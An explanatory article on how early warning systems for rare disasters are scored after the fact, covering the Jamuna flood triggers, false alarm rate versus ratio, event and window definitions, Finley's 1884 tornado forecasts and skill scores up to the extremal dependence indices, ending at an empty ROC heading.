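# Scoring early warning systems for rare catastrophes after the fact

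## What an early warning system does and how its record is counted

An early warning system is a set of indicators, together with rules for when they raise an alarm and who receives it. An indicator is a measured quantity that people expect to change before a disaster, such as the height of a river, the number of fever cases at clinics, or the count of troops near a border. Governments, aid agencies and armies run such systems for floods, tornadoes, epidemics, wars and financial crises. Once a system has run for some years, somebody has to judge whether it works by matching its past warnings against the disasters that occurred. This is fairly routine for everyday weather but much harder for disasters that come once in a decade or once in a lifetime.

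*Early warning system*, an entry in the terminology of the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), gives a wider definition with four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one part can make the whole system fail. An evaluator can therefore ask whether the alarm was correct or whether it made anyone safer, and the two answers may differ.

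### One flood warning from gauge to outcome

The Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called along most of its course through Bangladesh, floods every monsoon, in some years badly. In June 2020 the UN and the Red Cross and Red Crescent agreed on what they would do before the next bad flood. Their plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), uses one gauging station, Bahadurabad, and two thresholds. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a warning goes out.

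The readiness threshold uses GloFAS, a global flood model. The alarm goes out when the model's ten-day-ahead forecast gives a more than 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic meters per second over three days, which is expected about once in five years. The action threshold is met when Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre forecasts, five days ahead, a water level more than 0.85 meters above the government's "danger level".

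Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains why the trigger is 0.85 meters above the danger level. At about one meter above it, water comes over the floors of houses and people have to leave. Fifty-five years of records suggest that floods reach this height roughly once in ten years. But the five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimeters, so the planners set the trigger 15 centimeters lower. This makes the system less likely to miss a disaster when the forecast is slightly low, but more likely to send an alarm for a flood that doesn't reach the floors.

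Under the plan, a monitoring team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society logged the forecasts twice a day. When a forecast reached a threshold, the team would notify the UN's senior official in the country and the aid agencies by email and WhatsApp, and the UN's emergency fund would send out approval letters it had already written.

On Saturday, 4 July, the GloFAS forecast reached the readiness threshold, and the fund made its allocation within four hours. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, the UN team that had checked the thresholds against past floods, puts the sum at $5.2 million. On 11 July the national forecast showed the river crossing the action threshold on 15 July, and the agencies began handing out cash, livestock feed and hygiene kits. The river crossed on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast, and stayed above the threshold for six and a half days. By the time the water became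 dangerous, according to Hassan, more than 220,000 people had received help.

A warning runs from indicator to threshold, alarm, decision and outcome, and in this case nearly every step went right. But this is only one case, and a system that raised the same alarm every July would also have been right in July 2020.

### The two-by-two table

Evaluators judge a warning system as a whole by sorting every occasion into one of four cells in a table. EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a teaching page for weather forecasters, builds the table from whether there was a warning and whether there was an event. A hit is an event with a warning before it, and a miss is an event without one. A false alarm is a warning that no event followed. A correct negative is an occasion with neither a warning nor an event.

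A hypothetical country has 50 districts and a 20-year record, which gives 1,000 district-years (one district watched for one year). Disaster struck in 10 of them. The system warned of 8 of these disasters and raised 40 false alarms.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 40 false alarms | 48 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 950 correct negatives | 952 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

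The base rate, which is how often the event occurs whatever the warnings, is 10 in 1,000, or 1% a year for each district. Three more figures come straight from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of disasters that a warning preceded: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the system issued a warning: 40 out of 990, or about 4%.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no disaster followed: 40 out of 48, or about 83%.

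The false alarm rate divides the 40 false alarms by the 990 quiet district-years, which gives 4%. The false alarm ratio divides the same 40 by the 48 warnings, which gives 83%. An official who reads only the rate will think the system excellent, but a district governor who has to act on the warnings will find that five out of six come to nothing. The two figures differ so much because disasters are rare. Quiet years outnumber them so heavily that false alarms in even a small fraction of quiet years can exceed the number of disasters.

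Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the exact relation. Pollanen derived it for the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest, but it is Bayes' theorem rearranged and holds for any alarm. Write b for the base rate and L for the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. Then

share of warnings that are correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − b) / b) × (1 / L)).

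In the invented country, L is 0.80 / 0.0404, or 19.8, so a warning is about twenty times as likely before a disaster as before a quiet year. Even so, only one warning in six is correct, because (1 − b) / b is 99, 99 divided by 19.8 is 5, and the share of correct warnings is 1 / (1 + 5). For half the warnings to be correct at this base rate, L would have to reach 99. A system that still caught 8 of the 10 disasters could then raise only 8 false alarms, instead of 40.

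The same formula shows what happens when a system keeps its hit rate and false alarm rate but is used where disasters are more or less common.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 4% | 31% |
| 1% | 80% | 4% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 4% | 98% |

A false alarm ratio depends on both how well the system tells dangerous years from safe ones and how rare the danger is, so comparing two systems by this ratio is unfair unless they face similar base rates. Various skill scores try to address this by comparing a system's record with what chance or a simple rule would achieve.

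Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by meteorologists who had written "rate" for "ratio" in an earlier paper. It also reports that, of the 26 articles that used the terms in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Weather services call the hit rate the probability of detection, and epidemiologists call it sensitivity. The false alarm rate is also called the "probability of false detection", as in DTC's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*. Epidemiologists usually report the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that were correct, or one minus the false alarm ratio. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a claim such as "a 5% false alarm rate".

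Before the 2020 season, the Jamuna planners applied their rules to the years since 1987. Hassan reports that the readiness threshold was reached five times. In 1988 and 2019 the river then crossed the action threshold, but in 1995, 2003 and 2004 it did not. In 2013, 2016 and 2017 the river crossed the action threshold without a readiness alarm. That makes two hits, three false alarms and three misses, so the hit rate is 40% and the false alarm ratio is 60%. Hassan lists "how often will we act in vain?" among the questions for disaster managers, and on this record the answer is three times in five. If each monsoon season from 1987 to 2019 counts as one entry, there are also 25 correct negatives, and the false alarm rate is 3 out of 28, about 11%.

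The number of correct negatives depends on how quiet time is divided into periods, and that choice is arbitrary. Counting by the week instead of by the season produces many more correct negatives, which pushes the false alarm rate toward zero even though the forecasts haven't changed. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks*, which tested warning signs for dengue in Asia and Latin America, left out correct negatives because it was hard to define a period with no alarm and no outbreak. The hit rate and the false alarm ratio can still be calculated without them, but the false alarm rate cannot.

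The US National Weather Service likewise judges its tornado warnings without counting correct negatives. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) lists the service's official goals as a probability of detection of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. The service has met the false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years since 2011 but has consistently missed the detection and lead time goals. The false alarm goal allows about seven in ten warnings to be false, which is more reasonable than it sounds because tornadoes are so rare at any one spot.

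### Warning windows and lead times

Every cell of the table also depends on the warning window, the period after a warning within which the event must occur for the warning to count as correct. A Brazilian study, *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, linked a warning to an outbreak only if the warning came during the outbreak or within four weeks of it.

In war, the choice of window can determine whether a warning counts as a hit or a false alarm. During the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, describes that winter's warnings as valid when issued. They are all false alarms if the window is one week, but hits if it is several months. After several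 predicted dates had passed without an attack, the French and Dutch governments failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. On the Jamuna, the readiness alarm gave ten days and the action alarm gave three. A system with a high hit rate can still be useless if its lead time is shorter than the time people need to act, so evaluators report hit rate and lead time together.

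The National Weather Service calculates a tornado's average lead time by splitting its track into one-minute segments, measuring the time from the warning to the tornado's arrival at each segment, counting segments without a warning as zero, and taking the mean. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), the research institute's summary of its own evaluation, points out a flaw in this method: the longer a tornado lasts, the longer its average lead time. If a warning comes ten minutes before touchdown and the tornado lasts less than a minute, the lead time is about ten minutes. If the tornado instead stays on the ground and inside the warned area for twenty minutes, the official figure is about twenty, though people at the point of touchdown had the same ten minutes to take shelter.

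### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services distinguish tactical warnings from strategic ones. Grabo draws the line by how much time is left. A warning is tactical once the enemy's forces are in motion or past recall, and strategic if it comes early enough for countermeasures. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, draws it by content. Tactical warning covers when, where and how an adversary will strike, while strategic warning covers changes in the level or character of a threat that should make officials reconsider how ready they are. The two definitions usually classify a warning the same way.

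The Jamuna alarms were tactical in Davis's sense because they named a place and a date. The river's longer record supports a strategic warning that severe floods are becoming more common there. Hassan notes that floods crossed the action threshold in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, and that the once-in-ten-years water level is 20 centimeters higher when calculated from records since 1991 than from records since 1964. The strategic warning may be more valuable because it bears on where to build houses and how high.

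A tactical warning fits the two-by-two table because it comes with a rough time window. A warning that "the danger of war is rising" has no date, so a year of peace does not refute it. It also doesn't usually arrive as a single warning that an evaluator could enter in a cell. Grabo describes a stream of reports and estimates that grow firmer as evidence accumulates, and insists that none of it counts as warning until the decision-maker has received it and found it convincing. Davis explains that analysts who wait for hard evidence warn too late to be useful, while those who speak early may lack the evidence to persuade anyone. Davis cites a 1996 working group that proposed asking whether the country stood at an appropriate level of readiness, instead of whether it was surprised. That is probably the better question for policy, but it replaces a count with a judgment about what level would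 have been appropriate.

### Why the record of rare disasters is hard to read

Rare catastrophes leave few outcomes to count. The National Weather Service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, so one year is enough to score its warnings, but the Jamuna record from 1987 to 2019 has only five floods above the action threshold. The readiness alarm caught two of those five, and including its success in July 2020 raises the hit rate from 40% to 50%. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025), the current version of the UN plan, records activations only in 2020 and 2024. Because the plan has since adopted improved forecasting models, those two activations tested earlier versions. Surprises on the scale of Pearl Harbor are even rarer, and Davis lists only five major failures of US warning between 1941 and 1990.

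Warnings can also change what happens. A flood alarm doesn't affect the water level, so it can be checked against the river gauge at Bahadurabad. But a government warned of an attack can mobilize, and Grabo observes that this may deter the enemy or provoke a pre-emptive strike that would otherwise not have come. If mobilization deters the attack, the warning is self-defeating and is counted as a false alarm even though it worked. If it provokes one, the warning is counted as a hit that it helped to cause. To sort these cases correctly, an evaluator would need to know what would have happened had no one acted, which nobody can observe. Grabo remarks that warning successes may go unnoticed even inside the government, and Davis that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of them. Flood warnings on the Jamuna have the same problem if they are scored by household losses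 instead of water levels, because the cash and livestock feed distributed before the flood can affect those losses.

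## Deciding what counts as the event and as a correct warning

The flood planners on the Jamuna had a gauge at Bahadurabad and an agreed water level, but most warning systems have no such ready definition of the event. Before calculating a score, evaluators must decide how severe an outbreak or a bank failure has to be to count, which list of past events to trust, how long after a warning the event may come and still count, and whether ten alarms in ten weeks are ten warnings or one. These choices can change a score more than a real improvement in the system would.

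### The same alarms under two rules

Suppose a town tracks a disease every week for three years. Outbreaks begin in weeks 20, 60, 100 and 140. Its warning system raises an alarm in 16 weeks, which fall into five runs, and gives no warning of the last outbreak.

| Weeks with an alarm | Next outbreak | Weeks from first alarm to outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | Week 20 | 7 |
| 35 | Week 60 | 25 |
| 57–58 | Week 60 | 3 |
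| 80–87 | Week 100 | 20 |
| 94–95 | Week 100 | 6 |

A strict evaluator requires the outbreak to begin within four weeks of the alarm and counts every alarm week as a separate warning. A lenient evaluator allows eight weeks and counts each run of alarm weeks as one warning, timed from its first week.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks warned of | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Hit rate | 25% | 75% |
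| Warnings that no outbreak followed | 14 of 16 | 2 of 5 |
| False alarm ratio | 88% | 40% |

An official who saw only the strict column might well shut the system down, and one who saw only the lenient column would probably extend it. Most of the gap comes from the length of the window. If the lenient evaluator kept the eight weeks but counted every alarm week, the false alarm ratio would be 9 out of 16, or 56%. Both windows can be reasonable, since four weeks suits a town that can keep extra clinics open for only a month after an alarm, and eight suits a town that uses the alarm to order supplies.

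Repeated alarms also make the "hits" cell of the two-by-two table ambiguous. Under the strict rule, the system warned of one outbreak with two correct alarms (weeks 57 and 58), so the cell holds a one if the evaluator counts outbreaks and a two if the evaluator counts alarms. The hit rate is calculated from the number of outbreaks warned of, and the false alarm ratio from the number of correct alarms.

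### How severe an outbreak has to be

The Brazilian dengue study from the previous section, *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, shows the effect of severity in real data. The researchers took weekly counts of primary-care visits for dengue-like illness in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities from October 2022 to March 2024. Their algorithm raised a warning when a week's count rose far above a 12-week baseline. They compared the warnings with the official register of probable dengue cases. An outbreak began when the register showed more than 100 cases per 100,000 people over eight weeks, which is the health ministry's lower threshold; the higher one is 300.

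At the lower threshold, the system caught 76.6% of 5,391 outbreaks, and 36.5% of its warnings were correct, so the false alarm ratio was 63.5%. The hit rate is generous because a warning raised in the middle of an outbreak also counted as a hit. Only 48.5% of outbreaks had a warning before they began.

At the higher threshold that last figure rises to 68.4%. The system hadn't become any faster. Cases take longer to reach 300 per 100,000 than 100, so the same warning has more time to come first. But the higher threshold also leaves more warnings with no outbreak to match, as a count of municipalities over the whole period makes plain:

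| Municipalities with | Outbreak = 100 per 100,000 | Outbreak = 300 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and outbreak | 3,057 | 2,177 |
| Warning only | 2,076 | 2,956 |
| Outbreak only | 126 | 63 |
| Neither | 311 | 374 |

Of the 5,133 municipalities that had a warning, 40% never had an outbreak by the lower threshold and 58% never had one by the higher threshold. This count ignores timing, so it is cruder than the study's own scores. Still, the choice of threshold determines whether the system looks slow or alarmist.

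### How early and how late a warning may come

HealthMap gathers news articles and official notices about disease from the web. EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources), which the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with partners, pools several such systems, including HealthMap. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2022) tested both on seasonal influenza in 24 countries, chosen to vary in region, language and income. It compared them with FluNet, the WHO's weekly count of laboratory-confirmed influenza, from January 2013 to December 2019. The HealthMap data covered six and a half of those years, and the EIOS data only the last two, because EIOS started in November 2017.

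FluNet gives case counts but no outbreak dates. The team therefore used one statistical method to find shifts in the level of both the laboratory counts and the number of news reports. They treated a jump in the reports as the alarm and a jump in the laboratory counts as the event.

The team counted an alarm as timely if it came within two weeks before or after the outbreak began. Official influenza figures usually arrive more than two weeks late, so an alarm two weeks into an outbreak can still come before them. The team reasoned that an alarm more than two weeks before the start was probably a false positive.

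The researchers found that the two systems together raised an alarm at some point for 175 of 238 outbreaks (73.5%), but did so inside the two-week window for only 22 (9.2%). HealthMap gave no timely alarms in 12 of the 24 countries, and EIOS gave none in 19. In 15 countries, EIOS alarms came after more than half of the outbreak had passed.

Both percentages are correct, but 9.2% is the less misleading one for systems sold as early warning, though it may understate how well they work. The test used only the number of articles, whereas analysts also read them. Ordinary winter flu also gets little news coverage, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the same systems would detect a strange new pneumonia.

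### Whose record counts as the truth

The FluNet onsets were themselves produced by an algorithm, and laboratories in Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam had tested so few people that epidemic and quiet periods were hard to tell apart. Vietnam was also one of the two countries where EIOS had its highest rate of timely detection, one outbreak out of two.

A reference record can also be late. In *The Comparison of Three Statistical Models for Syndromic Surveillance in Cattle*, Veldhuis, Swart and colleagues (2020) looked for drops in milk deliveries from about 21,000 Dutch dairy farms to detect two viruses new to the country. They checked whether an alarm came before the first suspected case that farmers or vets reported in each district. For the Schmallenberg virus, in 2011, the best method raised an alarm before 71% of these first suspicions, and it raised no false alarms in 2010, a quiet year.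 For bluetongue, in 2006 and 2007, every method scored badly. But many of the bluetongue alarms came several weeks before the first official suspicions, and in 2006 animals had been ill for 12 to 17 days before anyone reported them. If those alarms were the first real signs of infection, the scores are too low because the reports were late. Some researchers avoid this problem by adding simulated outbreaks with known start dates to the data.

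Economists have argued over the reference record for longer, because no laboratory test can confirm a banking crisis. The most detailed list is Laeven and Valencia's (2026) *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, which covers 1970 to 2025. They count a crisis when the banking system is in clear financial distress and the government intervenes significantly, meaning it takes at least three of six measures such as nationalizations, deposit freezes or liquidity support above 5% of the banks' deposits and foreign liabilities. Very heavy losses can qualify on their own. Laeven and Valencia say they set these thresholds by judgment.

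Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*, compared an earlier edition with two other widely used lists, one by Caprio and colleagues and one by Reinhart and Rogoff. The comparison covered 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. Caprio's list and Laeven and Valencia's both set out to record systemic crises, but of the 549 country-years that at least one of them marked as a crisis, they shared only 239. They also disagreed about when famous crises began:

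| Crisis | Caprio and colleagues | Reinhart and Rogoff | Laeven and Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1992 | 1992 | 1997 |
| Norway | 1990 | 1987 | 1991 |
| US savings and loan | 1988 | 1984 | 1988 |

A warning issued for Japan in early 1996, with the 24-month window common in work on currency crises, is a hit if the crisis began in November 1997, the month Laeven and Valencia chose. If the crisis began in 1992, the warning was four years late. Chaudron and de Haan tried to settle such cases with data on bank failures and losses. They dated the worst of the Japanese crisis from November 1998 and judged Laeven and Valencia's list the most accurate of the three lists. That depends on a threshold they chose (failed banks' losses above 10% of the banking sector's equity in a month), which they invite readers to change.

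The choice of crisis list also affects which indicators seem to work. Širaňová and Zeleňák (2021), in *Outliers do Matter*, tested indicators that the European Commission uses to spot economic imbalances against three crisis lists, using the same countries and years for each. A country's share of world exports had a statistically significant link to later banking crises on the lists of Caprio and Klingebiel (an earlier version of Caprio's list) and of Laeven and Valencia, but not on Reinhart and Rogoff's. The real exchange rate and the unemployment rate were significant on Caprio and Klingebiel's list and on Reinhart and Rogoff's, but not on Laeven and Valencia's. No indicator was significant on all three lists, and government debt was not significant on any of them.

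The lists differ in more than how they date the same crises. When Širaňová and Zeleňák let start dates differ by a year, agreement between Laeven and Valencia's list and Reinhart and Rogoff's rose from 0.59 to 0.99, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the rise overstates how well the lists match, because the looser rule matched 17 more crises while dropping from the comparison another 45 that appeared only on Reinhart and Rogoff's list. The indicators still disagreed afterwards.

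Lists of crises also change. The 2026 edition of Laeven and Valencia's list adds eight crises with start dates from 2014 to 2016 that were missing from the 2020 edition, including Angola in 2015. A 2014 warning of a banking crisis in Angola would therefore count as a false alarm under the 2020 list but as a correct warning under the 2026 one. For Europe, the ESRB's *European financial crises database* (2023) provides official dates based on an index of financial stress and the judgment of national and European authorities. Using the same list makes evaluations comparable, but any mistakes in the list will affect all of them.

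### When several alarms are one warning

In Colombia, health authorities track dengue with an "endemic channel", a chart of the expected level and upper limit of cases for each week, based on earlier years. *Endemic Channel Parametrization in Dengue Surveillance* (Umaña, Montenegro-Torres and colleagues, 2026) defines warnings and outbreaks on this chart. A warning starts with the first of at least two consecutive weeks between the expected level and the upper limit. An outbreak starts with the first of at least three consecutive weeks above the upper limit, provided that cases had been below it for at least two weeks. A single week above the expected level doesn't count as a warning, so an outbreak preceded only by such a week counts as unwarned.

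The Brazilian researchers instead counted a first warning as a false alarm if further warnings did not follow for at least two consecutive weeks. A one-week warning with no outbreak after it therefore raises the false alarm ratio in Brazil but does not affect it in Colombia.

Another difficulty with the Colombian chart is that it defines both the warning and the outbreak. To keep zeros from spoiling the calculation, Umaña and colleagues added 0.001 to the weekly counts instead of 1, and their combined performance score rose by 23% on average. Some of that gain may come from a change in which weeks count as outbreaks.

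An evaluation also needs a rule for counting events. Arinik, Interdonato and colleagues (2023) note in *An Evaluation Framework for Comparing Epidemic Intelligence Systems* that there is no unified standard for what an epidemiological event is, and they define one as a single detection of a virus in a particular host at a particular place and date. By that kind of count, Europe's 2021–2022 bird flu season had thousands of events, including 2,467 outbreaks in poultry and 3,573 detections in wild birds, while someone whose job is to warn of epidemics would count one event.

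### Warnings that nearly came true

Each rule so far forces a yes-or-no judgment. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes and colleagues objected that the official scoring of weather warnings gives forecasters no credit for a close call, and they proposed adding close calls as a separate category. If a warned storm produces a tornado a mile outside the warned area, the standard table treats the warning as if no tornado had formed.

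If an alarm went out on the Jamuna and the river peaked five centimeters below the floors of the houses, anyone counting flooded homes would score the alarm as false, though few people on the riverbank would call it a mistake. Laeven and Valencia keep a "borderline" category for similar cases among banking crises, with three new entries in the latest edition. Credit Suisse, which failed in March 2023, is not among them. The Swiss central bank's emergency lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, below the 5% threshold, and reaching 5% would have met only one of the three measures required.

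The way close calls are counted can change a score a lot. Suppose 10 of the 40 false alarms in the invented country of 50 districts were close calls. The false alarm ratio is 83% if they count as false alarms and 63% if they don't.

Close calls are also an easy way to excuse a bad record, since almost any false alarm can look like a close call to the person who raised it. The category is safe only where someone measures severity on a scale and sets the margin in advance, such as a river peak within 10 centimeters of the floors. Near-disasters that came without a warning should also be recorded, or the system gets credit for warning of near-disasters but no penalty for missing them. The cleanest practice is to report close calls separately and let readers add them to whichever side they prefer.

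### Writing the rules down first

Four decisions with just two reasonable options each can produce 16 different scorecards from one record of alarms. An evaluator who already knows the outcomes can unintentionally choose options that make the system look better or worse, since each choice is defensible on its own. Nobody can check for this later if the choices were never published. Umaña and colleagues found that in 2022 only 12 of the 28 Colombian departments with dengue published an endemic channel, and only 8 of those stated which kind of average it used.

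Rules fixed beforehand should be based on what the people receiving the warning can do with it, as the two-week limit for HealthMap was based on the delay in official figures. They should specify the severity threshold, the reference list and its edition, the window, the treatment of late and repeated alarms, and the margin for a close call. Often the disasters have already happened, and the next best option is to publish the result under every plausible rule, as the Brazilian researchers did for their algorithm's settings. The 12 combinations of settings gave hit rates from 76.0% to 85.5% and false alarm ratios from 63.5% to 69.5%. If the reference list changes, a written rule also lets the evaluator rescore the same warnings on both editions and separate the effect of the new list from any change in the system.

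## Scores for rare events

Once an evaluator has settled what counts as an event and as a correct warning, they can fill in the four cells of the table. Most people then want a single number that sums up how good the warnings were. The share of forecasts that were correct is probably the worst choice for rare events, though it is the most obvious one. Meteorologists learned this in 1884 from the tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps.

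### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Finley forecast for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, whether conditions favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

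Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months G. K. Gilbert, of the US Geological Survey, pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Yet Finley's forecasts had some skill. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because 2,680 of the 2,803 forecasts were correct negatives, most of which anyone could have got right.

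### What the critics proposed

Gilbert instead left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or occurred: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.23. He then corrected this ratio for luck. Issuing 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 occasions would produce an expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and the bottom gives 0.22. More hits raise both ratios, and a miss lowers them as much as a false alarm does.

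The meteorologist Henry Hazen objected that a tornado five miles outside the warned district counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm and as a miss. In Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Finley's forecasts for June 1885 score 15% by Gilbert's ratio and 49% with partial credit for nearby tornadoes.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce scored forecasts by subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made a share i of the forecasts, and that a guesser who says "tornado" with a fixed probability g made the rest. The hit rate is then i + (1 − i)g and the false alarm rate is (1 − i)g, so the difference is i. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52, which one would expect from a forecaster who was infallible about half the time and guessed otherwise.

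The Heidke score applies Gilbert's correction for luck to accuracy. The random forecaster would average 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct negatives, or 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all. Finley had 52.4 more, and a perfect forecaster would have had 147.4 more, so the score is 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36. It is named after Heidke, who proposed it in 1926, but Murphy traces it to the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who derived it in 1888 and claimed no scientific value for it. Several of these scores were invented more than once. Meteorologists also call Gilbert's ratio the threat score or critical success index, and Peirce's score the true skill statistic.

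The odds ratio, a later addition, divides the odds of a warning before a tornado (28 to 23) by the odds of a warning when no tornado came (72 to 2,680), which gives 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, wrongly gives 45 to 1 as the odds that one of Finley's warnings would be a hit. The odds of a hit were 28 to 72.

### Which of them to trust

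Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that only Peirce's score suits rare and severe events. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Heidke score is 0.62 for both, and Gilbert's ratio and the odds ratio are also the same for both. Peirce's score is 0.82 for the forecaster with one miss and 0.50 for the forecaster with five. Ebert and Milne think this ranking is right because missing a disaster is usually worse than a false alarm.

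The same feature can also reward a forecaster for issuing many more false alarms. On Finley's counts, one more hit adds 1/51 to Peirce's score and one more false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so the score rises even with 53 extra false alarms for each extra hit. Finley would have scored higher, for example, if he had issued 540 more warnings and caught only 11 more tornadoes, or about one for every 49 extra warnings.

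| | Finley's record | With 540 more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 55% | 76% |
| False alarm ratio | 72% | 94% |
| Gilbert's ratio | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Heidke score | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Odds ratio | 45 | 12 |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Every score except Peirce's falls sharply. Peirce's score counts a missed tornado as 54 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well match the actual harm, but the figure comes only from the number of quiet days per tornado. Ebert and Milne make a good case against the Heidke score, but a forecaster judged on Peirce's score alone could do well while issuing far too many warnings.

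In 1893 the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could adequately score forecasts. He preferred to list what followed each kind of forecast, as in the 28% and 0.9% above. Those two figures are still the quickest fair summary of Finley's work.

### Why the scores fade as events get rarer

Researchers can use rainfall to study how scores behave as events become rarer, by raising the threshold that defines an event and rescoring the same forecasts. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) did this in *The extreme dependency score* with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As the threshold rose, accuracy climbed toward 100%, while Gilbert's corrected ratio and Peirce's score fell toward zero. This happened both to the Met Office's forecasts and to naive forecasts that repeated the previous six hours' rainfall.

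The scores fall because forecasters catch a smaller share of extreme events than of ordinary ones. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system whose hit rate held steady as events became vanishingly rare. The effect can be seen in a hypothetical forecaster that issues exactly as many warnings as there are events and has a hit rate equal to the square root of the base rate. The Peirce and Heidke scores are equal for such unbiased forecasts. The last column gives the extremal dependence index (EDI), which the next part explains.

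| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Gilbert's ratio | Peirce and Heidke scores | Odds ratio | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 86% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5.6 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 10% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 12 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 34 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99.98% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 102 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row the forecaster catches one event in a hundred. A guesser issuing the same number of warnings would catch one in ten thousand, so the forecaster is a hundred times better than chance. But Peirce's score is only 0.01, which most readers would take to mean no skill. The odds ratio grows without limit as the forecasts catch a smaller share of events, which makes them look better.

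When events are rare, Peirce's score is also little more than the hit rate. There are so many quiet occasions that the false alarm rate is usually close to zero, and subtracting it changes almost nothing. Finley's hit rate was 0.55 and his Peirce score was 0.52.

### The extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues proposed a score that measures how quickly hits decline as events get rarer. At Eskdalemuir it settled near 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and near 0.35 for the naive ones, so it still distinguished them at heavy rainfall. But the score ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who warns every day gets a perfect 1.

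Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011), repaired this by bringing in the false alarm rate. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, their index is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

A guesser's hit rate H equals the false alarm rate F, so the index is 0. In the invented forecaster's table, F is close to the base rate and H is the square root of the base rate, so log F is about twice log H and the index approaches (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or one third. A companion index, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H so that swapping events with non-events doesn't change its value.

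The index depends only on H and F, so it doesn't change with how often disasters happen. Ferro and Stephenson give an example with a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%. When the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the 2008 score drops from 0.59 to 0.34, though the forecasting is no worse. The EDI stays at 0.67. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested the index on wind forecasts from the Croatian weather service and found it consistent for frequent events as well.

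The index has two drawbacks for early warning systems. First, Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating it only after adjusting the warning threshold until there are as many warnings as events. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes and left no underlying measurement whose threshold could be adjusted, so his EDI of 0.72 is only a rough guide. Second, the index equals 1 whenever there are no misses and at least one correct negative. Records of catastrophes are normally short, and a system that has faced two disasters and warned of both gets a perfect score even if it also raised 500 false alarms.

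The index also doesn't measure what share of warnings are false. The invented country of 50 districts has an EDI of 0.87, though five out of six of its warnings are false. If disasters there became ten times rarer and the hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, the EDI would not change, but the false alarm ratio would rise to 98%. That stability is useful for comparing two systems, but people deciding whether to evacuate need the false alarm ratio.

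### The ROC curve and its area

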